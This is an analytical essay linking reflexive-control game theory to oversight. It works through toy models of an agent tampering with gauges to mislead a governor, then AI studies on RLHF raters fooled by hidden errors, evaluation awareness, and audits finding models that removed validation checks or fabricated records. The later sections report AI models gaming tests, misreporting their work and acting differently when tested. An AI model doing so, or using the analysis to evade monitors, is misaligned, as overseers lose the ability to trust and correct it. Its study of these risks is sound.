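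The principal must also know the general shape of the agents' preferences. The median rule assumes single-peaked preferences, which means an expert likes a decision less the further it is from their own view on either side. Suppose the expert who holds 2 dislikes compromise so much that, if 2 is out of reach, they want the highest figure possible. They will then report 10 and move the decision from 6 to 6⅔. If agents may instead rank the possible outcomes in any order, and there are at least three outcomes, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategy-proof rule that can select every outcome must let one agent dictate.

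Some recent work assumes the principal knows less in advance. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) consider a planner who hasn't thought of some relevant possibilities. They show that a mechanism with several rounds can lead to the outcome that would be efficient if everybody pooled what they were aware of. Their result relies on payments and assumes that each agent's value for an outcome doesn't depend on what the others know.

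Reports must also be the agents' only way to influence the result. If the expert who holds 2 privately persuades the one who holds 6 that the right answer is 4, all three can report their views truthfully and the decision will still move from 6 to 4. An agent who could alter the readings the principal uses to set its rule could also get around that rule.

Even when all these conditions hold, truthful reporting may not be the only equilibrium. If all three experts report 4, the median is 4, and none can change it alone. Two of them would prefer a higher figure, but neither gains by being the only one to tell the truth. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because truth is a dominant strategy, so neither would lose by telling it.

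### When the experts are wrong about each other

So far, the experts have either known one another's views or not needed to. *Reflexion and Control Mathematical Models* has a section on reflexion in planning mechanisms, and Novikov's lecture slides list "reflexive strategy-proofness" as a topic. The three-expert example connects the two theories because, under averaging, an expert's best report depends on what they expect the others to report, and therefore on their beliefs about the others' views.

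Suppose the expert who holds 6 wrongly thinks it is common knowledge that the other two hold 2 and 4. He then expects them to report 0 and 2, so he reports 10, which would make the decision 4. The others actually report 0 and 10, as before, so his mistake about one colleague moves the decision to 6⅔, higher than he wanted.

In their 2004 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili let the principal exploit this. They observe that manipulation by experts is a traditional subject, while hardly anyone had studied manipulation by the organiser. They find that an organiser who can shape the experts' beliefs about one another's opinions has a fairly wide range of collective decisions within reach. With views of 2, 6 and 9 and a simple average, the range runs from 2⅓ to 8⅔:

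- For 8⅔, the principal tells the experts who hold 2 and 6 that both of their colleagues hold 0. They report 6 and 10, and the third expert reports 10.
- For 2⅓, it tells the experts who hold 6 and 9 that both of their colleagues hold 10. They report 0 and 7, and the first expert reports 0.

Under the median rule, these lies have no effect. Reporting truthfully is each expert's best choice whatever the others do, so their beliefs about one another don't matter and the decision stays at 6. A strategy-proof rule therefore protects the principal and the experts from each other's manipulation, as long as the principal lies only about what the other experts think. A lie that changes an expert's own view of the right answer still works.

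Research combining the two theories is at an early stage. Novikov writes that his school has hardly considered how to design planning and incentive mechanisms for agents who reason to different depths. He counts the 2024 paper by Petrov and Chkhartishvili, in which the principal tells agents about their incentives individually, as the first work of this kind.

### Has anyone modelled a subordinate that shapes the principal's beliefs?

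Misreporting in these models works without deceiving anyone. The expert who reports 8 gets his way because the rule adds 8 to the total, and it would do so even if the principal knew that his view was 6. A subordinate would be practising informational control only if the principal formed a belief from what the subordinate showed it and then chose its best action given that belief.

No model of this kind by the Moscow school has been found. Novikov's 2026 survey covers both planning mechanisms and informational control at length but describes none. It notes that Western economists also study the manipulation of beliefs, but that in their models the manipulator is a player in the game and not "a principal choosing the awareness structure". In the school's planning theory, the principal expects agents to lie and chooses a rule that makes lying pointless, while in informational control the agents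 trust what the principal tells them.

The nearest case within the school is a model of a customer and a contractor in Novikov and Chkhartishvili's 2004 book. Only the contractor knows how efficient he is. Novikov and Chkhartishvili find that varying the customer's beliefs about his efficiency can make any contract price within a certain range a stable informational equilibrium. Suppose a job is worth 20 to the customer and costs the contractor 6, and they agree to split the gain evenly. The price is 13. If the customer believes the cost is 12, the price is 16, which is what she expects, so she sees no sign that her belief is wrong.

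A contractor who could create that belief would earn 10 instead of 7. But Novikov and Chkhartishvili's summary of the result doesn't specify who varies the customer's beliefs, and they don't present it as a theory of subordinates who deceive. In Geraskin's oligopoly model, the firms that create a false belief mislead a competitor, not a superior.

Mikhail Gorelov has studied subordinates who deliberately distort information while the principal audits some of their reports. He belongs to a neighbouring Russian school, founded by Yuri Germeier, which looks for the best result a principal can guarantee itself. Novikov treats that line of work separately from reflexive games, and his account of it has no tree of beliefs for the subordinate to influence.

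## Can the theory describe a governed agent that misleads its governor?

The Moscow theory has most of what is needed to model a governed agent that shapes its governor's beliefs. The governor is the controlling party and the governed agent is the controlled one. If an inspectorate limits how much a chemical plant may produce, the inspectorate is the governor and the plant is the governed agent. In the theory's usual models, the governor influences what the agent believes. In the reversed model, the governed agent chooses what the governor believes, and the governor responds with its controls, such as a cap, a tax or an inspection.

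In their 2014 survey, Novikov and Chkhartishvili describe control as a loop in which the principal acts on the controlled system and receives feedback about its state. They add that the controlled system may itself predict and assess what the principal does. Novikov also reports on models from a research school in Rostov in which a supervisor relaxes the requirements on an agent in return for a bribe. The bribe changes the supervisor's payoff, so it amounts to motivational control directed upwards. Misleading the supervisor would be the informational counterpart, but in the Rostov models everyone is fully informed.

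### What carries over and what does not

The governed agent's problem has the same form as the principal's:

max over I in ℑ of Φ(u(I), I)

- ℑ is the set of awareness structures that the agent can create in the governor.
- u(I) is the control that a governor with the beliefs I chooses.
- Φ(u, I) is the agent's payoff, less the cost of creating the beliefs I.

Three of the theory's notions fit this problem without much change:

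- **Phantom agent.** The governor sets its controls for the agent as it imagines it. If the governor imagines an honest plant, it will choose controls that suit an honest plant.
- **Stability.** The deception lasts only as long as what the governor sees fits what it believes.
- **Cost of forming beliefs.** Faking records takes effort and carries risks, and the agent has to weigh these against the lighter controls it hopes for.

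Other parts of the theory do not fit, mainly because the manipulator is now a player with moves of its own. The Moscow principal has no place in the awareness structure, which is the tree of the agents' beliefs about the state of nature and one another. The tree has no entry for what the agents think the principal wants, so their trust in its messages is a separate assumption. A governed agent does appear in its governor's tree, because the governor has to predict what the agent will do. Whether the governor trusts the agent's figures therefore depends on a belief in the tree, which can be right or wrong.

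The governed agent also produces part of what the governor sees. A plant that runs its own gauges can change what the inspectorate's observation function returns, and the inspectorate may not know it. In the Moscow theory, influencing what the other side observes is only an extra option for the principal, but it is often a governed agent's main way to influence the governor's beliefs.

Finally, the governor can choose what to observe. It can take a second reading, send an inspector or keep the date of a visit secret, whereas the agents in the Moscow theory have to accept the observation functions they are given.

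The order of moves also differs. The firms in the two-firm market have a definite belief about demand before they see the price, whereas a governor usually sees a reading first and bases its belief on that reading. A reading can therefore surprise the governor only if it fits none of the situations the governor considers possible.

### A governor, a hazard and a reading

The following model is this reference's own illustration. A plant poses a hazard h, which is 10. The agent, which runs the plant, knows this, but the governor does not. Each month the interaction has three steps:

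1. The agent can shift the reading on a gauge downwards by any amount s, so that the gauge shows h − s.
2. The governor sees the reading and estimates the hazard.
3. The governor sets a restriction c equal to its estimate.

The governor wants the restriction to match the hazard, since too little is dangerous and too much is wasteful. The agent loses 2 for each unit of restriction, plus s²/2 for the shift, which represents the effort and risk of altering the gauge. An honest agent gets a restriction of 10 and loses 20.

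Suppose the governor thinks that restrictions cause the agent no loss. The phantom agent it imagines then has no reason to shift the reading, so the governor trusts every reading. With a shift of s, the real agent loses 2(10 − s) + s²/2, which is smallest at s = 2. The gauge then shows 8, the governor sets a restriction of 8, and the agent loses 16 + 2 = 18.

The governor sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs, because a reading of 8 is what it would see if the hazard were 8 and the agent had left the gauge alone. The agent also gets the restriction it expected, and so does the phantom agent, which thinks the hazard is 8. The equilibrium is therefore stable, but it is false because a governor that knew the facts would set a restriction of 10. To maintain it, the agent has to keep tampering with the gauge, spending 2 every month to save 4. If it stopped, the reading would jump to 10.

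Whether the deception can last depends on what else the governor sees. It would end, for instance, if an accident revealed the true hazard.

### How many readings, and who controls them

Suppose the governor has m gauges and expects them all to agree. The agent then has to shift every gauge by the same amount s, and each shift adds s²/2 to its loss. Its total loss is 2(10 − s) + m × s²/2, which is smallest at s = 2/m. At that point the loss is 2/m lower than if the agent were honest.

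| Number of gauges | Shift in each | Restriction | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | ½ | 9½ | 19½ |
| 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 19.8 |

More gauges make the deception smaller but never remove it, because in this model the agent loses almost nothing by shifting a gauge slightly. The result is the same if the governor averages the gauges without checking that they agree, since the agent's best shift in each gauge is again 2/m.

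Having more gauges helps only if the agent has to alter each one separately. If all ten send their figures through one computer, and the agent can alter the figures there as easily as it could shift one gauge, the ten gauges protect the governor no better than one would. To judge its protection, the governor should therefore count how many separate things the agent would have to alter.

The effect of extra gauges also depends on how the cost of a shift grows. Suppose that breaking into a gauge costs 3, after which the agent can make it show anything from 0 upwards. An agent that breaks into every gauge will set them all to 0, avoiding all restriction and saving the whole 20. With six or fewer gauges this costs at most 18, so the agent does it. With seven it costs 21, so the agent stays honest.

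A single gauge that the agent can't alter has a much stronger effect. It shows 10, so any gauge the agent has shifted will show a different number. The governor believes that nobody has altered the gauges, but no level of hazard would make unaltered gauges show both 10 and 9. The agent's deception therefore can't be stable, however many other gauges it controls. In the school's terms, the stable attainability set shrinks to a restriction of 10.

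This protection weakens if readings are inexact. Suppose the governor has two gauges, knows that their readings can differ by up to 1 without tampering, and sets the restriction at their average. If the gauge that the agent can't alter shows 10, the agent can shift the other from 10 to 9 without raising suspicion. The restriction is then 9½ and the agent loses 19½, so it still gains a little from the tampering. Control engineers study a similar problem, in which an attacker alters sensor data in ways that still look normal.

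Cyber security researchers have modelled checks that work only some of the time. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), a sender that may be malicious sends a message to a receiver, and a detector gives the receiver evidence about whether the message is true. According to *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), neither side can control the probability that the detector gives a warning, so the sender must allow for the risk that its deception will leak.

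The same idea can be added to the governor's single gauge. Suppose that whenever the agent shifts the gauge, even slightly, there is a 50% chance that an alarm goes off and the governor learns the true hazard. The agent's best shift then falls from 2 to 1. It gets a restriction of 9 or 10 with equal probability and loses 19½ on average, so it still gains ½ from shifting the gauge. To deter it, the governor would have to respond to each alarm with a restriction at least ½ higher than the hazard justifies.

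Even without this penalty, the deception is unlikely to last, because the chance of ten months passing without an alarm is less than 1 in 1,000. But a governor that was certain the agent had no motive would have considered an alarm impossible, and the Moscow theory has no general rule for what the governor should believe after one occurs. The receiver in the cyber security models avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to the sender's possible types and updating them.

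### What the governor believes about the motive

So far the governor has been wrong about both the hazard and the agent's motive. Its error about the hazard follows from its error about the motive, which we can show by correcting only its belief about the motive. In the one-gauge case again, suppose it is common knowledge that the agent loses 2 for each unit of restriction and s²/2 for a shift.

The governor can now work out that the agent will shift the gauge by 2, so it adds 2 to every reading. The gauge shows 8, the restriction is 10, and the agent loses 20 + 2 = 22. The agent doesn't deceive the governor, and it is worse off than if it couldn't alter the gauge. But if it left the gauge alone, the governor would see 10, add 2 as usual and set a restriction of 12, and the agent would lose 24. With a shift of 1 or 3, it would lose 22½.

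Economists call this signal jamming. The best-known example is Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which a manager works hard so that the market will think him talented. The market sees his output, which depends on talent, effort and luck. Because it knows he has a reason to work hard, it subtracts the effort it expects before judging his talent. It therefore judges him correctly on average, but he has to keep up the effort because working less would make him look less talented. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found that its results remained qualitatively the same.

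Holmström's model differs from the governor model in two ways. First, his manager doesn't know his own talent, while the governed agent knows the hazard. This doesn't affect the result, because the agent's best shift is the same whatever the hazard is. Second, the manager's effort produces something, whereas altering a gauge is pure waste.

Holmström's model also shows how the agent's effort depends on the weight that its audience gives to the signal. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a version with two periods, in which the manager's effort equals

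σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²),

where σ_θ² is the variance of talent and σ_ε² is the variance of luck. This fraction is the weight that a rational observer gives to the manager's output when judging his talent. It falls as output gets noisier, so it is less worthwhile to manipulate a noisy signal.

If the governor already had some idea of the hazard and its gauge was inexact, it would also give the reading a weight below 1. With a weight of ½, the agent's best shift is 1. As the governor learned more about a constant hazard, each new reading would count for less and the agent would have less reason to alter it. If the hazard kept changing, new readings would still matter, and the agent would still have reason to alter them.

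A governor often will not know whether the agent has a motive to mislead it. Suppose it thinks the agent will either leave the gauge alone or lower its reading by 2. A reading of 8 then means that the hazard is 8 or 10. To guard against the worst case, the governor adds 1 to the reading, so that it is wrong by at most 1. When the hazard is 10, an agent that lowers the reading gets a restriction of 9, while an honest agent, whose gauge shows 10, gets a restriction of 11.

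In the table, the honest agent dislikes restrictions as much as the other one but never alters a gauge. The hazard is 10 throughout.

| What the governor believes about the agent | Added to the reading | Restriction and loss of an agent that shifts the gauge by 2 | Restriction and loss of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no motive to alter the gauge | 0 | 8, loss 18 | 10, loss 20 |
| It may have a motive | 1 | 9, loss 20 | 11, loss 22 |
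| It certainly has a motive | 2 | 10, loss 22 | 12, loss 24 |

The dishonest agent's governor sees the same gauge reading, 8, in all three rows. Only its belief about the agent's motive differs, and that belief alone determines how much the shift misleads it. In this model, a governor that is right about the motive can't be misled about the hazard, provided it also knows how much a shift lowers the agent's payoff.

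The governor may also misjudge the agent's means. If a shift of s lowers the agent's payoff by s² instead of s²/2, its best shift is 1, not 2. A governor that knew the agent's motive but not which reduction applied would not know whether to add 1 or 2. It could limit its error to ½ by adding 1½.

A false belief about the agent's beliefs can have the same effect as a false belief about its motive. Suppose the governor knows that the agent hates restrictions, but thinks the agent expects an inspector who would discover any shift in the gauge. The phantom agent is then too afraid to alter the gauge, so the governor trusts the reading. If the real agent has learned that no inspector is coming, it can shift the gauge by 2 and get a restriction of 8. This is reflexive control in the school's sense, with the governor as its target.

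The agent's own beliefs matter less. If the governor knows about the motive but the agent thinks the governor doesn't, the agent still shifts the gauge by 2. It expects a restriction of 8 and gets 10, so it learns that the governor knows about the motive. It will still shift the gauge by 2 after that, for the reason given above. The school's stability condition therefore detects a change in what the agent knows, even though the agent's behaviour stays the same.

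Being honest leaves the agent 2 worse off in every row of the table. A more suspicious governor restricts the dishonest agent more accurately, but this doesn't make honesty more attractive, because the suspicion hurts both kinds of agent equally. The agent gains nothing by altering the gauge only if the governor's response depends less on it. With a reading that the agent can't alter, the governor can rely less on the gauge and set a restriction of 10 for both kinds of agent.

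### Why a deceived governor does not look further

How many readings a governor chooses to take depends partly on what it believes about the agent's motive. If the governor is sure that the agent has no motive, it expects a second gauge to show the same as the first and has no reason to pay for one. If it is sure of the motive and knows what a shift costs, it doesn't need a second gauge either, because it can already calculate the hazard exactly.

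A second gauge helps only a governor that is unsure whether the agent has a motive to mislead it. With two gauges, an agent with a motive lowers each reading by 1, so the governor adds ½ to the reading and is wrong by at most ½, compared with 1 when there is one gauge. A gauge that the agent couldn't alter would remove the error altogether.

If the agent can remove the governor's doubts about its motive, it also removes the governor's reason to check. A governor can protect itself by deciding on checks in advance and carrying them out even when they seem pointless. It may also want a second gauge for other reasons, such as the chance that the first will break, and will then have one even if it trusts the agent completely.

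The timing of checks also matters. Suppose the governor announces that it will use an unalterable gauge in March. The agent will leave its own gauge alone that month, whether or not it has a motive to mislead, because the governor would notice any shift. The two gauges will agree, and the governor will know the hazard for March but learn nothing about what the agent does in April. If the governor took the agreement as evidence of good character, the agent could deceive it more easily in April because of the check.

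If the agent doesn't know when the check will come, the governor does learn something when the gauges agree. Suppose the governor checks one month in four, at random. When it checks, it finds the true hazard and sets the restriction accordingly. If the agent considers only the current month, its best shift is 1½ and it gains a little over 1 on average. The governor then learns the agent's motive at the first check in which the gauges disagree. From that month on, the governor adds to the readings, and the agent loses more than it would have by being honest throughout. Unannounced checks therefore deter an agent more the longer it expects to deal with the governor.

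### Tests that an agent can falsify

Economists have studied how a governor should design its observations when it knows the agent may tamper with them. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, give the example of car emissions. Manufacturers have used "defeat devices", software that makes a car run more cleanly in a test than on the road. A regulator that trusts the test results will approve cars that break the limit.

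A small change to the governor model shows their main idea. Suppose the governor grants or refuses a licence and wants to license plants with a hazard of up to 10. A licence is worth 2 to the agent, and a shift of s still costs s²/2, so no agent will shift the gauge by more than 2. If the governor licenses every plant whose gauge shows 10 or less, plants with a hazard of up to 12 will get a licence. If it lowers the limit to 8, a plant with a hazard of 10 can just qualify by shifting its gauge by 2, and a more dangerous plant would need a shift that costs more than the licence is worth.

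The governor then makes the right decision about every plant, though plants with a hazard between 8 and 10 get their licences by cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification because it serves the test designer's interests. Correcting the limit by 2 has the same effect as adding 2 to the reading when the motive is common knowledge.

Their general model has a designer who publicly commits to a test, an agent who wants approval, and a receiver who decides whether to give it. The receiver wants to approve the agent if the agent's quality s is positive, but not if it is negative. The agent secretly chooses how to falsify what goes into the test. The receiver sees the result, allows for the falsification she expects, and approves if the expected benefit is positive.

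The results depend on how much falsification reduces the agent's payoff. Perez-Richet and Skreta plot an example in which s is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2, approval is worth 1 to the agent, and raising the apparent quality by d reduces the agent's payoff by γd/(1 + d). The table gives the best test for each of their three values of γ.

| Cost factor γ | Quality that earns the top chance of approval | Approval of agents the receiver wants | Approval of agents the receiver does not want |
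|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | None |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | Up to 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | Up to 13% |

With γ = 2, the designer raises the standard from 0 to 1. An agent with quality just above 0 reaches it at a cost of almost 1, while for an agent below 0 the cost would exceed the value of approval. With γ = 1.3, raising the standard isn't enough, because an agent just below 0 could appear to have the highest quality, 2, at a cost of about 0.87 and gain 0.13. The designer therefore gives such agents a 13% chance of approval if they don't manipulate the test, which is just enough to stop them from cheating. With γ = 1, the designer also has to refuse some good agents, because a higher chance of approval would attract more bad ones.

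This differs from the planning theory in which Burkov's fair play principle makes honest reports the best choice. In that theory, a false report does not itself lower the agent's payoff. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, falsifying does lower it, and the best test has to make some good agents falsify, because a test that gave them no reason to would let more bad agents through. If falsifying did not lower the agent's payoff, the test would give the receiver no information, and she would have to decide from what she already knew.

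Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a receiver who can see how the agent falsifies. The designer can then give the test several grades, so that a good grade counts for less the more the agent falsifies. This helps most when falsifying takes little effort, and it is the only way to get useful information when falsifying takes none. An independent gauge has a similar role in the governor model, because the governor can use it to see how far the agent has shifted the other gauge.

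Their theorem for covert falsification doesn't cover the governor model's costs. It requires that reaching a target in two steps never costs less than reaching it in one. In the governor model a shift of s costs s²/2, so two shifts of 1 cost 1 in total, while a single shift of 2 costs 2. The licence example is simple enough to solve directly, without the theorem, so the table doesn't give a method for other kinds of cost.

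A more important limit for this question is that their receiver knows the agent's motive and the cost of falsification. She may approve somebody she would rather have refused, but she has allowed for that risk correctly. In the governor model's terms, she is never in the top row of the table of beliefs.

In *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), the agent can falsify its score, but how difficult or unpleasant this is depends on hidden traits such as skill at gaming or discomfort from lying. An agent might therefore leave its score alone either because it doesn't mind restrictions, or because it minds them but finds cheating too unpleasant or difficult. The governor can trust the score in either case, but a change in the agent's skills would end its honesty only in the second.

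*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes research by Frankel and Kartik, and by Ball, on a principal who has to infer an agent's real quality from a score that also reflects its gaming ability. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, the main lesson of that research is that information about gaming ability tends to crowd out information about quality. If gaming ability is public, falsification in those models doesn't make the score less informative, because better agents also falsify to higher levels and the order stays the same. Similarly, in the governor model, a shift of 2 that everybody expects leaves the readings as informative as before, but a shift that might be 0 or 2 makes them less informative.

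The more a governor relies on a test, the more the agent gains by manipulating it. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study this problem in *Dynamic Test Design*, where a principal can hire an agent, fire him, or keep him on probation and test him. A bad agent sees which test she has chosen and can then spend resources to produce the evidence that a good one would. To prevent this, she has to limit how intensively she tests, so she learns more slowly.

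Cetemen and Dilmé also compare a principal who can commit to a future course of testing with one who can't. A principal who can't commit decides at each moment whether to go on. Except at beliefs that stay unchanged while nothing happens, her tests produce either only passes, which lead her to hire, or only failures, which lead her to fire. A principal who can commit keeps the same test throughout the probation, even when she is almost certain what kind of agent she has. Such a fixed rule would also help a governor that wrongly trusts the agent, because the governor would keep testing after its beliefs had stopped giving it a reason to.

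## How well does that description fit AI systems and the people who oversee them?

Someone who rates an AI system's work is in much the same position as the governor with its gauge. Developers train many AI systems partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of a system's work and pick the better one. An algorithm uses their choices to estimate how much they value each kind of work, and further training steers the system towards the work with the highest estimates. The raters often see only part of what the system did. For example, a chatbot may have read web pages that its user never saw. In this comparison, the system is the governed agent, and the rating takes the place of the restriction.

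### A rater who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the main formal study of this situation. In its model, a rater sees an observation and has a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced it. The rating is the average value of those sequences, weighted by their probabilities under B. For each policy, or rule by which the system acts, the study compares J, how good the policy is on average, with J_obs, how good it looks to the rater. If the events fully determine what the rater sees, RLHF with unlimited data leads to the policy with the highest J_obs.

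In their example, a software agent has to install a program, and the rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages. To add numbers, suppose that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. The log shows no output both when the agent hides a failure and when it doesn't try. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the expected value of a log with no output is −3.

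| Policy | True average worth (J) | How it looks to the rater (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | −3 |
| Try, and show errors | ½ | ½ |
| Try, and hide errors | 0 | 1½ |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the system's work by more than under the best policy, so the work looks better. If the rater thought the probability of hiding was above 5/6, they would value silence at less than −5, and the agent would do better to show its errors. In the study's simulations of the example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the calculated threshold.

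Too much suspicion from the rater also does harm. An agent may write a long log that the rater doesn't want, because a short one would look as if the agent had skipped the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the truly best policies don't look best to the rater, and RLHF finds a policy that isn't one of them, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

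The rater's mistake can last because nothing in a silent log contradicts the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues keep B fixed, so they don't examine whether the rater would learn. *RLHS* (2025) starts from that question. People are harder to influence about outcomes they have already experienced because they are less uncertain about them, so the paper proposes letting raters see outcomes before they give feedback. In the Moscow theory's terms, this adds the outcome to the rater's observation function. A rater who found out about the hidden failures would value the third policy at 0.

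The mistake also disappears if the rater knows the system's policy and reasons perfectly, since J_obs then equals J. Such a rater is like the governor that adds 2 to every reading. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Definitions of deception

The closest term in the Moscow theory is the stable false equilibrium, which doesn't require a deceiver. For example, two firms that share the false belief that demand is 9 can be in such an equilibrium.

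In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a person's goal, although only the person knows exactly what that goal is. They call it "interference" rather than "deception" when the assistant's action leaves the person with less information than another action with the same other effects would. Interference makes a person who knows the assistant's policy less certain, but her beliefs stay calibrated, meaning that events she thinks are 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

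Interference and deception can each occur without the other. A plant that always lowers its gauge by 2 deceives a trusting governor without making the reading any less informative. A gauge stuck at 5 gives no information, but it doesn't mislead a governor that knows it is stuck. Emmons and colleagues say that a person who takes readings at face value, as the trusting governor does, "observes naively". They also show that an assistant with no conflict of interest may interfere, for example to simplify a decision for someone who makes more mistakes with complete information.

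Ward and colleagues defined deception in terms of intention in 2023. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates their definition, S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, and T believes the proposition, which is false. That paper's version for algorithms adds that the deceiver does not operate as though the proposition were true. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains how to test for intention from behaviour alone. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The plant passes this test because, if the restriction were going to be 8 whatever the gauge showed, it would leave the gauge alone to save effort.

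The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls a system deceptive if its signals lead somebody to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system, whether or not the system intends this.

| Term | Does somebody have to be wrong? | What does the system have to do or gain? | Does the error have to survive later observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation (Lang and colleagues) | Yes, the rater overestimates the work | Its work has to look better | No |
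| Observation interference (Emmons and colleagues) | No | It has to withhold information | No |
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | Yes | It has to intend the other's decision | No |
| AI deception (the 2025 survey) | Yes | It has to benefit | No |
| Stable false equilibrium (Novikov and Chkhartishvili) | Yes | Nothing | Yes |

The trusting governor's case meets every definition except that of observation interference. A lie discovered the next day would meet Ward's definition but not the Moscow one.

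### Have trained systems misled the people who judge them?

Lang and colleagues tested their examples on simulated raters. For evidence about real people, Emmons and colleagues cite two experimental studies from 2024, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Williams and colleagues, which found that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

More recent evidence comes from systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. In December 2026 OpenAI described giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to its *How we measure alignment*, the audits found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These individual cases came from a search designed to find them, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

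*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, describes how a model's account of its own work briefly misled a human reader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat far less than its predecessors in a set of tests that offer a chance to cheat, but automated graders still marked some attempts as cheating. After reading the model's account of these attempts, peralice suspected a fault in the graders. Comparing the account with the code showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference was material. The post describes its findings as very tentative.

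### Systems that recognise a test

Managers who know when an inspector will visit their plant can make sure it follows the rules that day. Similarly, an AI model that recognises it is being tested may act differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, published results on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training two models to reason about rules against covert actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected these figures.

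Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn gave reasons to take the warning seriously in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). According to a summary of the talk, signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Because these are different models, the rise can't be attributed to training alone. But covert behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed test awareness and rarer when they induced it. A low rate of covert behaviour in tests may therefore understate the rate in real use.

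Later models recognise tests more often. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic didn't report how, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the openly available models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

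cheema's question about direction matters, because the largest comparison with real use found the opposite of what Hobbhahn's results suggest. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The test measured whether models respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

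The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this effect directly. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. They caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample.

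In the November blog post's one-line experiment, adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who studied other models. The sentence also revealed what the benchmark measures, which may partly explain its effect.

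An overseer who knows only that a test changes a model's behaviour doesn't know whether to adjust the result up or down, which makes the test worse than a gauge with a known bias. A wrong result doesn't always involve deception, because a model that misreads the purpose of a test and fails it gives its overseer a false picture without gaining anything.

### Does the system need beliefs and intentions?

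In the reversed model, the governed agent's choice of beliefs requires only a way to compare outcomes, which training can provide. Suppose the installation agent hides errors by chance in one attempt out of a hundred. Those attempts earn an average rating of 1½ and the others earn ½, so training makes hiding more common, even if nothing in the system represents a rater.

Novikov describes a similar case in his section on AI agents. Language models came to set prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, as simpler learning algorithms had done earlier. He attributes this to the learning itself, since the programs did not communicate.

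But this kind of training can produce only the tricks that past raters rewarded. The plant went further, shifting its gauge because it had learned that no inspector was coming. A system without a model of its overseer would shift the gauge whether or not an inspector was coming. Reflexive control, like the phantom agents in the stability condition, needs a system that can respond to such differences.

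One can check for this ability by changing only what a system believes about its overseer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave two versions of a model opposite beliefs. One believed that the grader rewards finished tasks while the company's leadership demands honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The researchers then gave both versions tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise or falsifying reports to a regulator. Early in reinforcement learning, the two versions behaved almost alike, but late in training they differed widely in how often they lied.

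*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* counts a system as accepting a proposition if it acts as though the proposition were true, and "belief" need mean no more than that here. In this sense, the late versions had beliefs about their overseer, specifically about what the grader wanted. The Moscow tree instead records what others believe about the state of nature and takes everyone's goals as known. The modeller can include beliefs about what the grader wants by making the grader's criterion part of the state of nature.

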